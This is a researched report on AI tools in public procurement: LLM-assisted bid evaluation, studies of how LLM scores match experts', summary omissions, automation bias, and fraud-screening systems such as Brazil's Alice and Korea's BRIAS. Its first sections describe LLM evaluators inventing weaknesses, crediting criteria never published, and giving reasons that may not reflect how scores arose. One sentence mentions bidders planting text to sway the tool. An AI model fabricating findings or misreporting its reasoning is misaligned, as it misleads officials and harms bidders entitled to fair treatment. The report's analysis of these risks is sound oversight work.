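To propose strengths and weaknesses, the LLM compares the bid with the criteria and lists where it exceeds or falls short of them. This already shapes the award when officials weigh value against price. In an American "best-value tradeoff", no formula converts quality into money. Officials record each bid's strengths and weaknesses and then decide whether the better bid is worth the extra cost. These findings are "essentially the entire basis for award", according to the law firm Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*

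Suppose one caterer charges €9,000 more than its rival. An official may decide to pay the difference if the list of its strengths includes "monthly dietitian visits" and "fresh fruit daily", but may reasonably refuse if the list mentions only the fruit. An invented weakness can be as damaging as a missing strength. Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (2026) reports that the losing bidder, TRAX, alleges an invented weakness counted against it in a US Army contract of roughly $450 million. An LLM might also praise recyclable packaging that the tender documents never mentioned, which would bring an unpublished criterion into the decision.

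To propose a score, the LLM also needs a scoring guide, such as a description of the menus that deserve 24 to 30 points. It returns a number and a paragraph of reasons, but the reasons are also generated text and may not describe what produced the number. The evaluator then starts from a proposed score, such as 24, instead of a blank form, and has to justify the score only if they change it.

### What governments have tried

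The General Services Administration's CALI (Contract Acquisition Lifecycle Intelligence) is one of the few government tools made specifically for evaluating bids. A contracting officer sent the tender documents and all the bids to CALI, which analysed the bids' format, forms, legally required declarations, and compliance with the tender's requirements. Evaluators could review the results before submitting final ones. The first three analyses are mostly form checks, but checking compliance can involve questions like the one about the lasagne.

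The GSA's *AI use case inventory* (2025) lists CALI as "Retired" but gives no reason and no accuracy figure. It describes CALI as still being trained on sample licence agreements from one purchasing programme, so the tool may never have evaluated a live tender.

The GSA's next inventory, updated in April 2026, lists neither CALI nor any other tool for evaluating bids. It does list two general assistants in use, Google's Gemini and the agency's own chatbot, GSAi. An evaluator could presumably ask either to summarise a bid, so evaluators may be using AI even without a dedicated tool.

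Finland's central purchasing body, Hansel, started two AI pilots in 2023, according to its *AI to improve the customer experience and improve internal efficiency*. One analysed tender documents, and the other processed requests to join dynamic purchasing systems, which are electronic lists of qualified suppliers that stay open to new firms. Deciding whether a firm qualifies for a list is closer to checking a form than to scoring a bid.

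Hansel's later accounts report no results from either pilot. Its *Digital services to assist customers developed* says Hansel's first generative AI tool in production was a chatbot that answers questions about the national procurement handbook. In 2025, Hansel's staff started twenty small projects to build AI agents. Its *AI clubs brought artificial intelligence closer to daily work* does not mention any that score bids.

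The Finnish consultancy Gofore (2026) lists checking bids against the tender documents as a structured task that suits AI. It also lists drafting procurement decisions, but that task fits less well because a decision has to give the evaluators' real reasons.

The US Defense Department has disclosed in several recent solicitations that it uses AI to help evaluate bids, according to Defense One. A Special Operations Command notice covers the use of AI to summarise bids, check compliance and identify possible strengths and weaknesses, though officials make the final judgement.

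The US Army also wants its own tools. Its *AI Enabled Source Selection Solution for Contract Proposal Evaluation* (2025) offered a small company up to $2 million over 18 months to develop a prototype, with a first version due 30 days after the award. "Source selection" is the American term for evaluating bids and choosing the winner. The Army expected to fund two such tools in fiscal 2026, according to Christ's *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery* (2026).

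*AI in Contracting* (Jewell, 2026), an essay by an Army contracting official, suggests that AI could summarise bids, help narrow the field and draft the evaluators' narratives. For generated documents in general, Jewell recommends aiming for a draft that is 70–90% finished and having a professional finish it. This is sensible for a statement of work, but an AI draft of an evaluation narrative would probably already contain most of the judgement.

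The Open Contracting Partnership's list includes only one scoring tool, from South Africa's National Treasury, which reportedly combines competence with criteria for Black economic empowerment. The entry's only source is a page on ResearchGate, a site where researchers share papers, so the entry is weak evidence that the Treasury uses the tool in live tenders.

### How closely LLM scores match experts' scores

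The most useful experiments concern research proposals. Like bids, proposals are long technical documents that a panel compares, but they usually don't compete on price. None of the experiments below used bids from a public tender.

*LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) compared LLM and human rankings of real proposals to use three instruments at the Spallation Neutron Source, a US research facility. The Spearman correlation between the rankings ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. If scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.8 means that the LLM and the humans would put about 80% of pairs of proposals in the same order. At 0.2 they would agree on about 57% of pairs, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

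The correlations rose to at least 0.5 once the researchers removed 10% of the proposals as outliers. A city can't discard outlying bids, because one might be from the caterer that should have won. The study's other results favour the LLMs more clearly, as they were no worse than human reviewers at identifying proposals likely to lead to publications and cost less than a hundredth as much.

An LLM is appealing partly because it can compare every proposal with every other. Three bids need only three comparisons, but 20 need 190 and 100 need 4,950, far too many for a panel. But the method would have to match the published one, so a city that has promised to score each proposal against a written description can't switch to ranking proposals in pairs.

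*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) found weaker agreement. It reanalysed data that Wennerås and Wold had used in the 1990s to show that Swedish peer reviewers favoured men. The best approach averaged the scores of several models, but the correlation of those averages with the expert panels' scores was only 56% of the correlation between the panels themselves. The models did almost as well with the title and abstract alone as with the whole proposal. The paper therefore calls their scores "pattern-based guesses" and doubts that they are evaluations in any meaningful sense. This is worrying for tenders, because the details that distinguish two caterers' bids are usually in the main text.

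The LLM scores in that study followed the same order as the human scores but differed in size, and such differences can change who wins a tender. In the northern lot, the cheaper caterer gets 50 points for price and the more expensive one gets 47.5. If a panel gave their menus 15 and 24 points, the more expensive caterer would lead by 6.5 points. If an LLM ranked the menus in the same order but scored them 23 and 24, the cheaper caterer would lead by 1.5.

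Older models have also rated suppliers directly. *One for All* (2025) had LLMs, including GPT-3.5, sort suppliers into four grades using weighted criteria such as whether deliveries arrived early, on time or late. Rating a delivery record is much easier than judging a promise to deliver on time, so good results on this task would be weak evidence that LLMs can score bids.

GPT-4o marked the Polish procurement exam far too generously on the law, but Karp and colleagues found that its marks for style and language were broadly similar to the jury's. An LLM evaluator might likewise recognise a well-written bid but miss that its plan won't work. GPT-4o might also have been lenient because LLMs had written all the answers, but it marked no human answers for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether this was a cause.

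Earlier LLM judges often favoured whichever text was presented first, or the longer one. A city can test a tool for such biases on its own past tenders by running each pair of bids in both orders, adding two pages of padding to one of them, and having an LLM polish the prose without changing the offer. The scores should stay the same each time. If they don't, the difference shows how many points a bidder could gain without improving its offer. Bidders may also plant text meant to sway the tool.

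### How a summary can break equal treatment

Suppose Brook and Larch bid for the northern lot at €171,000 and €180,000. The criteria are still price (50 points), nutritional quality (30) and reliable delivery (20). Larch offers, in an annex to its bid, a dietitian who will review every allergy menu each month, which earns nutrition points under the published scoring guide. The best features of Brook's bid are all in its opening pages.

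The city's tool produces a two-page summary of each bid. The Larch summary is accurate except that it leaves out the dietitian. The evaluators read the summaries, discuss them and choose every quality score themselves.

| | Brook | Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 50 | 47.5 |
| Delivery | 16 | 16 |
| Nutrition, from the full bids | 21 | 24 |
| Nutrition, from the summaries | 21 | 22 |
| **Total from the full bids** | **87** | **87.5** |
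| **Total from the summaries** | **87** | **85.5** |

Larch loses because the evaluators judged all the relevant parts of Brook's bid but only some of Larch's. That is unequal treatment, even though nobody intended it and a person chose both nutrition scores. The evaluators applied the published criterion correctly to what they read, so checking their scoring sheets wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Omissions are harder to catch than inventions. If the summary had credited Larch with a dietitian it never offered, an evaluator could have checked the proposal and found no such promise, but when a summary leaves out a feature, the evaluator doesn't know to look for it. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* includes a similar scenario, in which a losing bidder protests that AI summaries dropped important features from deep in its proposal. National Law Review's *Shadow AI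 in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) adds that summaries can blur the differences between competing bids, which evaluators need to see.

The city could reduce the risk by using the LLM as an index. For each criterion, the tool would list every relevant passage with a page number, and the evaluators would read those passages in full. The tool could still miss the annex, so someone would have to read the whole bid at least once. Alternatively, each caterer could write a two-page summary with page references. The summary would be promotional, but Larch would be unlikely to leave out its dietitian.

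### Is a human final decision enough?

Agencies usually respond to these worries by keeping a person in charge. Christ quotes Patrick Colleran, an Army acquisition manager, as saying of the planned tools, "We're not removing humans from the loop." Human oversight protects bidders only if the person has enough time and information to disagree with the software.

Having evaluators read the proposals themselves is a safeguard, but time is a serious obstacle because much of what AI saves comes from reading less. A scenario from George Mason University involves twenty proposals of several hundred pages each. At 300 pages per proposal and two minutes per page, each evaluator needs 200 hours to read them all, but under seven hours to read a ten-page summary of each. The evaluators in the scenario still read the proposals, which keeps the safeguard but gives up most of the time saved.

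Managers may also expect more work from each official. The GSA has asked companies for information about an AI purchasing platform for up to 250,000 users. One measure of its success would be an increase in contracts per officer, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Powered Procurement Revamp on GSA's To-Do List by December*. That could be an improvement if the software takes over only clerical work, but an officer with twice as many contracts has less time to look for an omitted annex.

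The accounts from the GSA, Hansel and the Army leave out how often evaluators overrule the software, which is the most useful figure. People tend to accept a computer's suggestions, which psychologists call automation bias, and the Veterans Affairs review showed that a promise of human review is weak evidence of how carefully anyone checks.

Even a published correction rate would be ambiguous. If evaluators changed 2% of the proposed findings, the tool might be very accurate, or the evaluators might be clicking "accept" without reading. The city could test this by planting errors in summaries of old bids. If evaluators caught only six of 20 planted omissions, human review would be a weak safeguard, even if they were reviewing in good faith.

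Defenders of AI can fairly reply that human panels aren't very reliable either. In its call for a tool, the US Army described its own evaluators as unevenly experienced, prone to fatigue and inconsistent in how they treat bidders. The Army was making a case for new software, but outside evidence also suggests that human reviewers are inconsistent. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a study by Jerrim and De Vries of 4,000 social science proposals found a correlation of only about 0.2 between reviewers. That is as low as the worst result for the LLMs at the Spallation Neutron Source.

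Averaging reviewers' scores helps, though, because individual quirks partly cancel out. By the standard formula, if single reviewers correlate at 0.2, the average scores of two panels of four would correlate at 0.5. Averaging four runs of the same LLM helps less because the runs share the model's faults. For example, an LLM can consistently give every caterer with a glossy menu three points too many.

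An LLM can't take bribes or do favours for friends as an official can, but an official writes its instructions, and a corrupt one could tell it to emphasise whatever the favoured firm does best. The city can make this harder by fixing the instructions before it opens the bids and using them for every bidder.

An agency can also keep the LLM's score from influencing evaluators by having them read the bids and record their own scores first. The tool can then look for disagreements. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* recommends this kind of cross-check for applications that happened to draw several harsh or several generous reviewers. Suppose one evaluator gives Brook's menus 28 points while the others and the LLM give about 19. The chair can ask that evaluator to explain the score from the bid. There may be a good reason, but a bribed evaluator would have to invent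 one that holds up when someone rereads the bid. This process saves no reading time, so it will appeal less to an agency that wants AI mainly for speed.

The same paper suggests using LLM scores to break ties between applications. This would be a poor rule for tenders because a losing caterer is entitled to reasons, and the city could offer little except a score that the paper describes as a guess.

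Using AI to reject proposals early also suits tenders less well than grants. The Spanish funder La Caixa uses LLMs to pick out proposals that are unlikely to succeed, with a quick human review to catch mistakes, according to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*. The city can reject a bid that breaks a mandatory requirement, but in an open tender it can't drop a valid bid merely because software predicts that it will lose, since the published criteria are supposed to decide that. An American agency that narrows the field in stages has more freedom, but it must still follow the method it announced.

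### When bidders write with AI

Bidders have LLMs too. Jeffrey Koses, a senior procurement executive at the GSA, said AI was lowering the cost of proposals and widening the pool of bidders, according to MeriTalk. The agency was reconsidering its timelines and evaluation methods as a result. Koses didn't want procurement to become a contest over "who can write the best prompt".

Many markets now attract only one or two bidders, so more would be welcome if their bids were usable. The US Department of Commerce's *Framework for AI Reporting (FAIR)*, written by the department's acquisition innovation lab, cites a 2024 survey in which some agencies found a 40% rise in proposals, nearly 90% of them non-compliant. The figures seem to come from ProposalHelper, a company that helps firms write bids, and it is unclear whether the 90% refers to all proposals or only the additional ones. An agency that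 went from 100 proposals to 140 would have 14 usable ones if 90% of the total failed, or four more usable ones than before if 90% of the additional 40 failed. Either way, officials would have many more proposals to sort through, which is a good reason to automate form checks before anything more ambitious.

The compliant bids may also be harder to tell apart. Writing a clear, detailed account of how a caterer would handle a broken-down van used to take some effort and experience, so evaluators could learn something about the firm from it. An LLM can now write one for a caterer without that experience. If the evaluators then use an LLM to summarise it, firms have a reason to write for the software. National Law Review already advises contractors to use precise terms and a clear structure so that AI summaries distort less of what they wrote. Writing this way helps human readers too, but firms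 that can afford such advice will benefit first.

One response is to make bidders disclose their use of AI. The US Department of Commerce's lab offers model wording for asking bidders which tools they used, what the tools contributed and how people checked the result. An agency could reject a bidder that fails to answer. The lab presents this as an idea, not official policy.

Asking bidders whether they used AI may not help much. As LLMs become ordinary office software, nearly every bidder will answer yes, so evaluators will learn little. They also can't deduct points for a yes unless the published criteria allow it. The model wording lets agencies check the answers with AI detectors, but a detector with a 5% false-positive rate would wrongly flag one in 20 firms that truthfully answered no.

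The lab also suggests more direct ways to test the firm. Agencies can use oral presentations and technical demonstrations, or phone a bidder to ask about the experience it claims. The city could taste the lunches, and it might ask Brook's kitchen manager what happens if the oven fails at ten in the morning. It would have to ask Larch the same questions and keep a record of both conversations. The scoring guide should reward the plan rather than the speaker's charm.

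Agencies can rely less on bidders' prose. The GAO's *Cinteot, Inc* (2026) describes an Army tender for professional services with a $50 billion ceiling, and rejects a challenge to its terms. The Army plans to make up to 350 awards to the highest-rated firms whose prices are fair and reasonable, without trading quality against price. It rates firms partly on verified scorecards and qualifying past projects. Fluent writing matters less here, and ordinary software can do the arithmetic. But a good new firm may have few past projects to put on its scorecard.

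## Do AI monitoring tools catch corruption and bid-rigging?

Monitoring tools help auditors find some bid-rigging and many badly prepared tenders, but there is little evidence that they lead to punishment for corruption. South Korea's competition authority credits its system, BRIAS, with ten bid-rigging cases in eight years. Brazilian auditors using a tool called Alice have stopped tenders worth billions of reais, but a study that followed 28 of Alice's successes found only one that led to a case against officials. Both tools depend mostly on fixed rules, although articles usually call them AI.

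### Three ways to find a suspicious purchase

The simplest method is a fixed rule. Suppose the city gives caterers 18 days to bid electronically for its school meals, when the law normally requires 30. A program counts the days between the notice and the deadline and flags the contract. The short deadline may be lawful if the city had a real emergency, so someone has to check whether it did.

Training a model requires past tenders that investigators have already sorted into rigged and competitive ones. The model might learn that in rigged tenders one firm often bids much lower than the others. If four caterers bid €171,000, €189,000, €189,500 and €190,000, the model would give the tender a high score, because the three losers don't seem to have tried to win. But their bids could also be high and close together because they buy food from the same expensive wholesaler.

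An anomaly model does not need past cases labeled as corrupt or clean. It compares each purchase with the rest and flags those that differ most, such as a meals contract that the city has changed nine times in a year when similar contracts changed once or twice. The changes could result from a bribe or from an innocent problem, such as a flooded kitchen. This method can find schemes that nobody has seen before, but it can miss common ones. For example, if every town in a region overpays by 20%, no single contract looks unusual.

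### What Alice reads and who gets its alerts

The Office of the Comptroller General (CGU), which audits Brazil's federal executive from within, built Alice, though some accounts credit the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), the country's supreme audit institution. Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira (2022), who are CGU auditors themselves, report in *Alice* that their colleagues wrote the first version in 2014 and gave the tool to the TCU in 2016. Each body has since developed its own version, which is why both appear in lists of AI projects.

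Alice began with a list of 21 common ways tender documents restrict competition, which the CGU's office in the state of Mato Grosso had compiled. The auditors wanted software to look for these restrictions so they wouldn't have to read every document in full. The government's purchasing portal used captcha puzzles to block automatic downloads, so the team paid people about 50 US cents per thousand to solve them. One auditor paid the bill personally.

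Every day Alice now collects around 500 tenders from the federal purchasing portal, the official gazette, and the portals of two state-owned banks and the oil company Petrobras, according to Borges, Belga and colleagues, in *ALICE*. The gazette matters because it lists direct awards. The CGU counted 40 risk checks in 2022, and Borges and colleagues count 37 automated tests, which fall into three groups:

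- Text tests search tender documents for suspicious wording. They use regular expressions, which are patterns such as "letter" within a few words of "manufacturer".
- Database tests compare suppliers with tax records, lists of barred firms and dozens of other government databases.
- A price test compares an item with past purchases, allowing for quantity, location and unit of sale.

*Inteligência artificial para identificação de indícios de fraude e corrupção* (Menezes, 2021) lists the red flags in the TCU's version, which are some of the best documented. One is a requirement that bidders hold a letter of accreditation from the manufacturer, which would let the manufacturer choose who can compete. Others are bidders with the same accountant, the same telephone number or similar addresses, since they may be one business posing as several.

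Most of these checks are fixed rules. Machine learning has a smaller role in the CGU's version, where it helps sort technology and medicine purchases and set reference prices. Borges and colleagues still list detecting collusion among bidders as future work.

The CGU emails its alerts each day to its own auditors and to the internal auditors of the buying bodies. At the end of 2024, Alice had 891 users in 305 organisations. Fewer than half of the users worked for the CGU, and the rest included staff of courts, states and cities. For purchases that meet set criteria for value and risk, Alice automatically opens an audit, and an auditor has to confirm or dismiss the alert.

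These audits are the source of Alice's best-known statistic. The OECD's 2025 chapter reports that Alice cut the average audit from 400 days to eight, but the eight-day audit is a check that Alice added to the CGU's work, not a faster version of the traditional audit. Auditors do this check within eight days of the tender notice's publication, so that the buyer can correct the documents before bidding. The 400 days are the average for a traditional audit, which usually looks at a contract during or after its performance. An auditor can find an inflated quantity in a notice within eight days, but can't find out whether the supplier later delivered rotten food.

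### What the billions measure

In 2023 Alice analysed 190,923 purchases and triggered 203 audits, or about one for every 940 purchases, according to *Robot Alice*, an entry on the website of the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. That ratio understates the CGU's activity, because Alice also analyses purchases that the CGU has no power to audit. In 2021 only a quarter of the purchases were within the CGU's remit. If the share was similar in 2023, the CGU audited about one in 240 of the purchases it had the power to audit.

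The 203 audits covered contracts worth R$27 billion, which the OECD converts to €4.15 billion. The average was R$133 million per audit, so the auditors were choosing large purchases. But the total value of audited contracts doesn't measure savings. An audit of the city's €450,000 meals tender would add €450,000 to the total even if the auditors found nothing wrong. If they found that the city had ordered too many lunches, and the city repeated the tender at €420,000, it would save €30,000.

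From 2019 to 2022, the CGU recorded R$9.7 billion in tenders that buyers suspended or cancelled after Alice's alerts. For the same years, it calculated a financial benefit of R$1.3 billion by its own accounting method, or about 13% of that amount.

Cancelled tenders often return in another form. After an alert in 2018, an air force unit in Brasília withdrew a tender for stages, tents and sound equipment, recalculated its price estimate and published a new tender for the same services, some in different quantities. Other purchases were dropped altogether. An army school planned to spend up to R$473,760 a year on catering for 14 events, with two menus that included prawns and Japanese food. After hearing from the TCU, it cancelled the purchase within two days of approving the result.

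Even the labels on these totals are unreliable. The CGU has described R$11.7 billion as the value of tenders that received alerts between 2019 and 2023. That can't be right, because the audits that Alice's alerts triggered in 2023 alone covered more than twice as much. It probably represents the total for suspended and cancelled tenders with another year added.

Rocha and colleagues also cite a study that credits the TCU's version with R$3.8 billion in benefits in 2019, about 13 times what Menezes found for 2017 to 2020 combined. The CGU recorded R$3.74 billion in suspended or cancelled tenders in 2019, so one agency's result may have been credited to the other.

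### How BRIAS scores a tender

The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), which enforces competition law, has run the Bid-Rigging Indicator Analysis System (BRIAS) since 2006. BRIAS screens for tenders in which the firms may have agreed on the winner beforehand. The commission explained the system's scoring in a note to the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations* (2022).

The main indicator is the win rate, which is the winning price divided by the price the authority expected. Competing firms usually undercut the expected price, so a winning bid close to it is suspicious. For an ordinary purchase of goods or services, a win rate of 99% or more scores 40 points, and a rate from 98% to just under 99% scores 35. Other indicators, such as a small number of bidders, bring the maximum score to 100.

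If a tender scores more than 85, BRIAS examines purchases of the same product over the previous three years. The tender's own score then counts for 70% of the final score and the product's history for 30%. For example, if a tender scores 90 and the product's history scores 60, the final score is 81 (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60). An officer considers other evidence, such as links between the bidders, before deciding whether to open an investigation.

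The Open Contracting Partnership attributes this work to "sophisticated AI models", but the commission itself describes a points table. A planned upgrade would make the label more accurate. According to Korea's note in the OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026), BRIAS is due to gain indicators based on networks of firms and a search method that recognises similar products under different descriptions.

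The points table at first used the same four indicators for every kind of tender, including construction projects where firms compete mainly on design and have less reason to cut their prices. It flagged around 1,000 tenders a year as suspicious, too many for investigators to use. The KFTC introduced separate indicators for different types of tender in 2018, and the number of tenders scoring above 85 fell from 1,227 in 2017 to 297 in 2021.

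*Recent Competition Policies and Cases on Bid Rigging in Korea* (Son, 2025) reports that BRIAS analysed 40,170 tenders in 2023. The widely repeated figure of 300,000 transactions a day must therefore be a count of something else, perhaps all activity on the national purchasing platform.

### How many cartels BRIAS has found

From its launch until September 2015, BRIAS uncovered only three bid-rigging cases. Its record improved after the upgrade. Between 2018 and 2021, the KFTC opened 26 investigations based on BRIAS, fined firms in nine and issued warnings in four. The latest official count, from June 2026, is ten cases with fines over the past eight years. If the two counts use the same definition, BRIAS has led to fines in about one case beyond those nine.

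That is a small part of Korea's enforcement. The KFTC made 18 bid-rigging decisions in 2025 alone, according to JD Supra's *Global Cartel Fines Surge To Highest Level Since 2021*. Investigators also rely on whistleblowers and on cartel members who confess in return for immunity. BRIAS still helps with many of those cases because investigators use its records to see which firms bid against each other. Son compares it to surveillance footage, which can provide leads but can't prove that firms made an agreement.

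BRIAS also missed one cartel for a long time. Lee's *10-Year Manhole Cover Collusion... Heavy Fines Imposed on 5 Companies* reports that five foundries rigged more than 1,000 tenders for manhole covers over ten years. BRIAS was running throughout, and it eventually helped the KFTC uncover the scheme and fine the firms KRW 2.1 billion in 2022. One possible reason for the delay is that BRIAS used to exclude purchases of goods and services below KRW 500 million. In 2015, only 4% of the contracts on the national platform met that threshold.

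The Open Contracting Partnership reports that fines from BRIAS cases were nearly 40 times the system's maintenance costs over seven years, but gives neither amount. Fines from 2018 to 2021 totaled KRW 13.4 billion (roughly $9 million). If the seven-year total was close to that, maintenance cost about KRW 48 million (some $33,000) a year. That might cover software support, but it surely excludes the investigators and the 2018 upgrade.

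The fines imposed may also exceed the money collected. At the end of 2025 the KFTC had KRW 429 billion in uncollected fines of all kinds, according to The Financial News' *KFTC left about 80 billion won in fines unpaid* (2026). On the other hand, the ratio leaves out lower purchasing costs, which may be the largest benefit. Son cites an OECD estimate that ending bid-rigging cuts these costs by at least 20%, so breaking up a long-running cartel could save authorities more than the fine brings in.

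### Accuracy on cases that are already known

Research models have produced more impressive results. The OECD's 2025 chapter cites a study by Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues in which algorithms detected collusion in procurement auctions with 81% to 95% accuracy. It also cites Katona and Fazekas, who analysed 119,000 Hungarian tenders from 2011 to 2020 and found that adding the tenders' text raised a model's accuracy from 77% to 82%.

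The Hungarian result suggests that the wording of a tender contains clues that prices and dates don't. A model given only the price and deadline would miss a restriction like the six-compartment tray. At the reported rates, adding the text would correct about 6,000 classifications across the 119,000 tenders, but more than 21,000 would still be wrong. These counts also depend on how the researchers labeled the tenders. Courts rule on very few tenders, so studies of this size usually need a substitute for proven corruption, such as single bidding. A model can predict that substitute well without finding corruption.

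Collusion studies have a similar problem even when they use real cartels, because investigators may have caught only the careless ones. Suppose there are 100 cartels, and investigators have caught ten whose bids followed an obvious pattern. A model that recognises nine of those ten appears to have a 90% success rate. If it would recognise only 20 of the other 90, which varied their bids, its true rate is 29%. Researchers can't calculate the true rate because they don't know about the other 90. Rigged tenders are also a minority in most markets, so many flags could be false, as with supplier screening.

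Some countries have few known cases to learn from. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has completed seven bid-rigging cases since 2014, according to its *Rigged bids, real costs*. The CMA estimates that bid-rigging could cost British taxpayers £1 billion a year, assuming it affects 2% of public procurement. If that is roughly right, the seven cases are a tiny and probably unrepresentative sample.

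An anomaly model doesn't need labelled cases, which are scarce, but someone still has to find out what its flags mean. Paraguay's procurement agency has a model that looks for patterns associated with tenders that suppliers challenged successfully, according to the Open Contracting Partnership. These disputes are useful data because their outcomes are known. But a cartel member won't challenge a tender that its cartel has rigged, and a supplier who fears losing future work may also stay quiet, so the worst tenders could be missing from the data.

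Portugal's Court of Auditors is combining fixed rules, statistical inference and machine learning to look for unpublished tenders, inflated prices and firms that take turns winning. Ukraine's ProZorro uses machine learning to flag risky tenders for auditors, and citizens can follow up through the monitoring site Dozorro. The Open Contracting Partnership and the OECD give no count of confirmed cases for the Paraguayan, Portuguese or Ukrainian tools.

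Spanish researchers have tried to predict corruption in whole provinces from factors such as economic growth and how long a party has held power. An auditor could use the forecast to decide where to send staff, but it contains no evidence about any particular contract.

### What happens after an alert

The number of purchases under review falls sharply between the first automatic check and the final human decision. The table combines the CGU's figures for 2021 with the KFTC's for 2018 to 2021.

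| Stage | Alice at the CGU, 2021 | BRIAS, 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases analysed | 139,566, of which 35,461 were in the CGU's remit | 113,853 |
| Flagged | 4,528 alerts | 297 in 2021 alone |
| Followed up | 646 recorded analyses | 26 investigations |
| Sanctions | No published count | 9 cases with fines, 4 with warnings |

The CGU recorded an analysis for only 14% of its alerts, though Rocha and colleagues note that auditors may have settled others informally by contacting the buyer. In Korea, half of the 26 investigations ended in a fine or a warning. That is a good rate for a tool that only provides leads, but it also depends on which leads the officer chose to pursue.

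Menezes went furthest in tracing what happened after the TCU's alerts. She took the 28 entries from 2017 to 2020 for which the court had reported a measurable saving, R$291 million in total, identified the responsible officials from the tender documents, and searched the court's website for cases against them. She found one case, over a furniture purchase by São Paulo's professional council for engineers, and the three officials involved still faced possible penalties when she finished in 2021. In the rest, the buyers corrected or cancelled their tenders, and the TCU didn't pursue anyone.

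Her search would have missed criminal cases and discipline by other bodies. The savings also came largely from better price estimates and lower quantities, so many of the officials had probably made honest mistakes. Menezes concludes that the study showed Alice's value in preventing waste, but not that Alice directly identifies fraud and corruption.

Prevention can be better than punishment, because stopping a bad contract is easier than recovering the money later. But when the army school cancelled its catering, the TCU closed the case because there was no longer a purchase to rule on. A corrupt official who withdraws a rigged tender as soon as an alert arrives may therefore lose nothing and can try again. Auditors could reduce this risk by recording who wrote each withdrawn tender and looking for repeats.

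Alerts are also of little use without staff to read them. The CGU's workforce fell from 2,884 in 2012 to 2,060 in 2020. When the agency opened Alice to all its auditors in 2015, use was voluntary, and some auditors feared they wouldn't have time for the alerts on top of their compulsory audits. By 2018 the CGU had stopped using Alice. A review found that the technology was adequate but that the auditors' procedures didn't require them to act on the alerts. The alerts produced results again only after the CGU built them into its normal audit process. Delay matters more for these alerts than for an ordinary audit because the tender goes ahead even if no one has read the email.

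In Korea, a single officer chose which BRIAS leads to investigate while also running other investigations. The officer had no fixed standards for choosing, and the KFTC acknowledged in a 2022 note that "biased decisions or mistakes can be made". An officer could overlook a cartel through carelessness or corruptly protect one by setting the lead aside.

Independence is a related problem in Brazil. The CGU belongs to the same executive branch that it audits, and many of Alice's other users work inside the bodies that do the buying. An internal auditor who reports to the head of an agency may hesitate to question a contract that person favours. The auditors' published accounts don't describe such pressure, though an agency would be unlikely to disclose it. Automatic audits help because nobody has to volunteer to open one, and sending the same alert to several organisations makes it harder for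 one of them to suppress it. The TCU, which is outside the executive, also runs its own checks.

### How officials and cartels can adapt

A red flag becomes less effective once the people it targets know about it. The KFTC based BRIAS's current indicators on cases it had decided in the five years before 2018, and acknowledged in 2022 that they didn't reflect later changes in how cartels behave. It has also published part of the scoring table. A cartel that knows a win rate of 99% earns 40 points can bid just under 98% of the expected price instead. If that price is KRW 1 billion, this would cost the cartel a little over KRW 10 million. The public would pay slightly less, but the cartel would keep most of its profit.

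Other indicators are easier to defeat. An official who wants to avoid a flag for single bidding can ask the favoured caterer to have a cousin's company submit a second, higher bid. The TCU sensibly checks for shared addresses, owners and accountants, but the caterer can then look for a company with no visible connection. Even an indicator that no longer catches anyone directly can make cheating riskier, though, because evading it involves more people who might confess. The KFTC gives full immunity from fines to the first cartel member to confess.

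Officials can adapt to Alice too. Its text tests look for known phrases, and a buyer who receives an alert learns which clause caused it. A dishonest buyer may then reword the restriction instead of removing it. An LLM could compare the meaning of the old and new clauses, but it would make mistakes of its own. The CGU plans to show alerts to officials while they are still drafting, which should prevent more errors but would also let a dishonest official test different wordings before publication.

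Keeping every indicator secret would be a poor solution because publicity may discourage some cartels. The KFTC mentions BRIAS in press releases for this reason, although nobody has measured the effect. An agency can announce that it monitors tenders and publish the general risks it looks for, while keeping the exact thresholds confidential and changing them regularly. Borges and colleagues report that the CGU reviews Alice's tests and switches off the worst performers. This reduces false alarms, but a test may also perform badly because offenders have learned to avoid it, and they could resume the practice it targeted once it is off.

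Auditors can estimate what a tool misses by checking a random sample of the purchases it didn't flag. If each of Alice's 4,528 alerts in 2021 concerned a different purchase, about 30,900 purchases in the CGU's remit had no alert. If auditors had checked 300 of those at random and found serious problems in six, that would suggest Alice missed roughly 620 problem purchases. The CGU could then use the six cases to decide which new tests to write.

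## Does AI concentrate contracts and decisions in fewer hands?

AI could steer public contracts towards fewer suppliers, but nobody appears to have measured whether it has. The risk of concentrating decisions is clearer, because whoever configures a shared tool can influence purchases that used to depend on many separate officials. The best-known case is Albania, whose prime minister gave an AI system the title of minister in 2025. No public evidence shows that the system has decided a tender. Prosecutors are investigating former leaders of the agency that built it.

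### Rules that spread contracts among suppliers

EU law has no general limit on how much public work one firm may hold. Lot caps, like the one in the school-meals tender, apply only within a single tender. An authority may limit how many lots a firm can win or how many it can bid for. Limiting wins is better for competition because a limit on bids forces caterers to guess where they have the best chance, and a lot might attract no good bidders.

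Grouping small purchases can shut out small suppliers. Suppose twelve schools in a city each buy €15,000 of bread from a different local bakery. A single €180,000 contract would save paperwork and perhaps money, but perhaps none of the bakeries could supply every school. The EU rule against splitting purchases doesn't require the city to use a single supplier, because it can still award twelve separate lots.

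US law protects small firms more directly. Federal agencies must normally reserve purchases between $15,000 and $350,000 for small businesses if at least two are likely to make competitive offers. They must also justify combining small contracts into one that is too large for a small firm.

AI makes it easier to group purchases because it can find similar ones under different descriptions. According to the Open Contracting Partnership, the US General Services Administration has a machine-learning model that sorts federal transactions into standard categories, partly to inform decisions about combining several agencies' spending. The model doesn't make those decisions. It shows managers where they could save by buying together, but not which suppliers, such as bakeries, would lose their only public customer as a result.

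### Measuring concentration and enforcing a cap

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share, so large shares count for more. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and one with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000.

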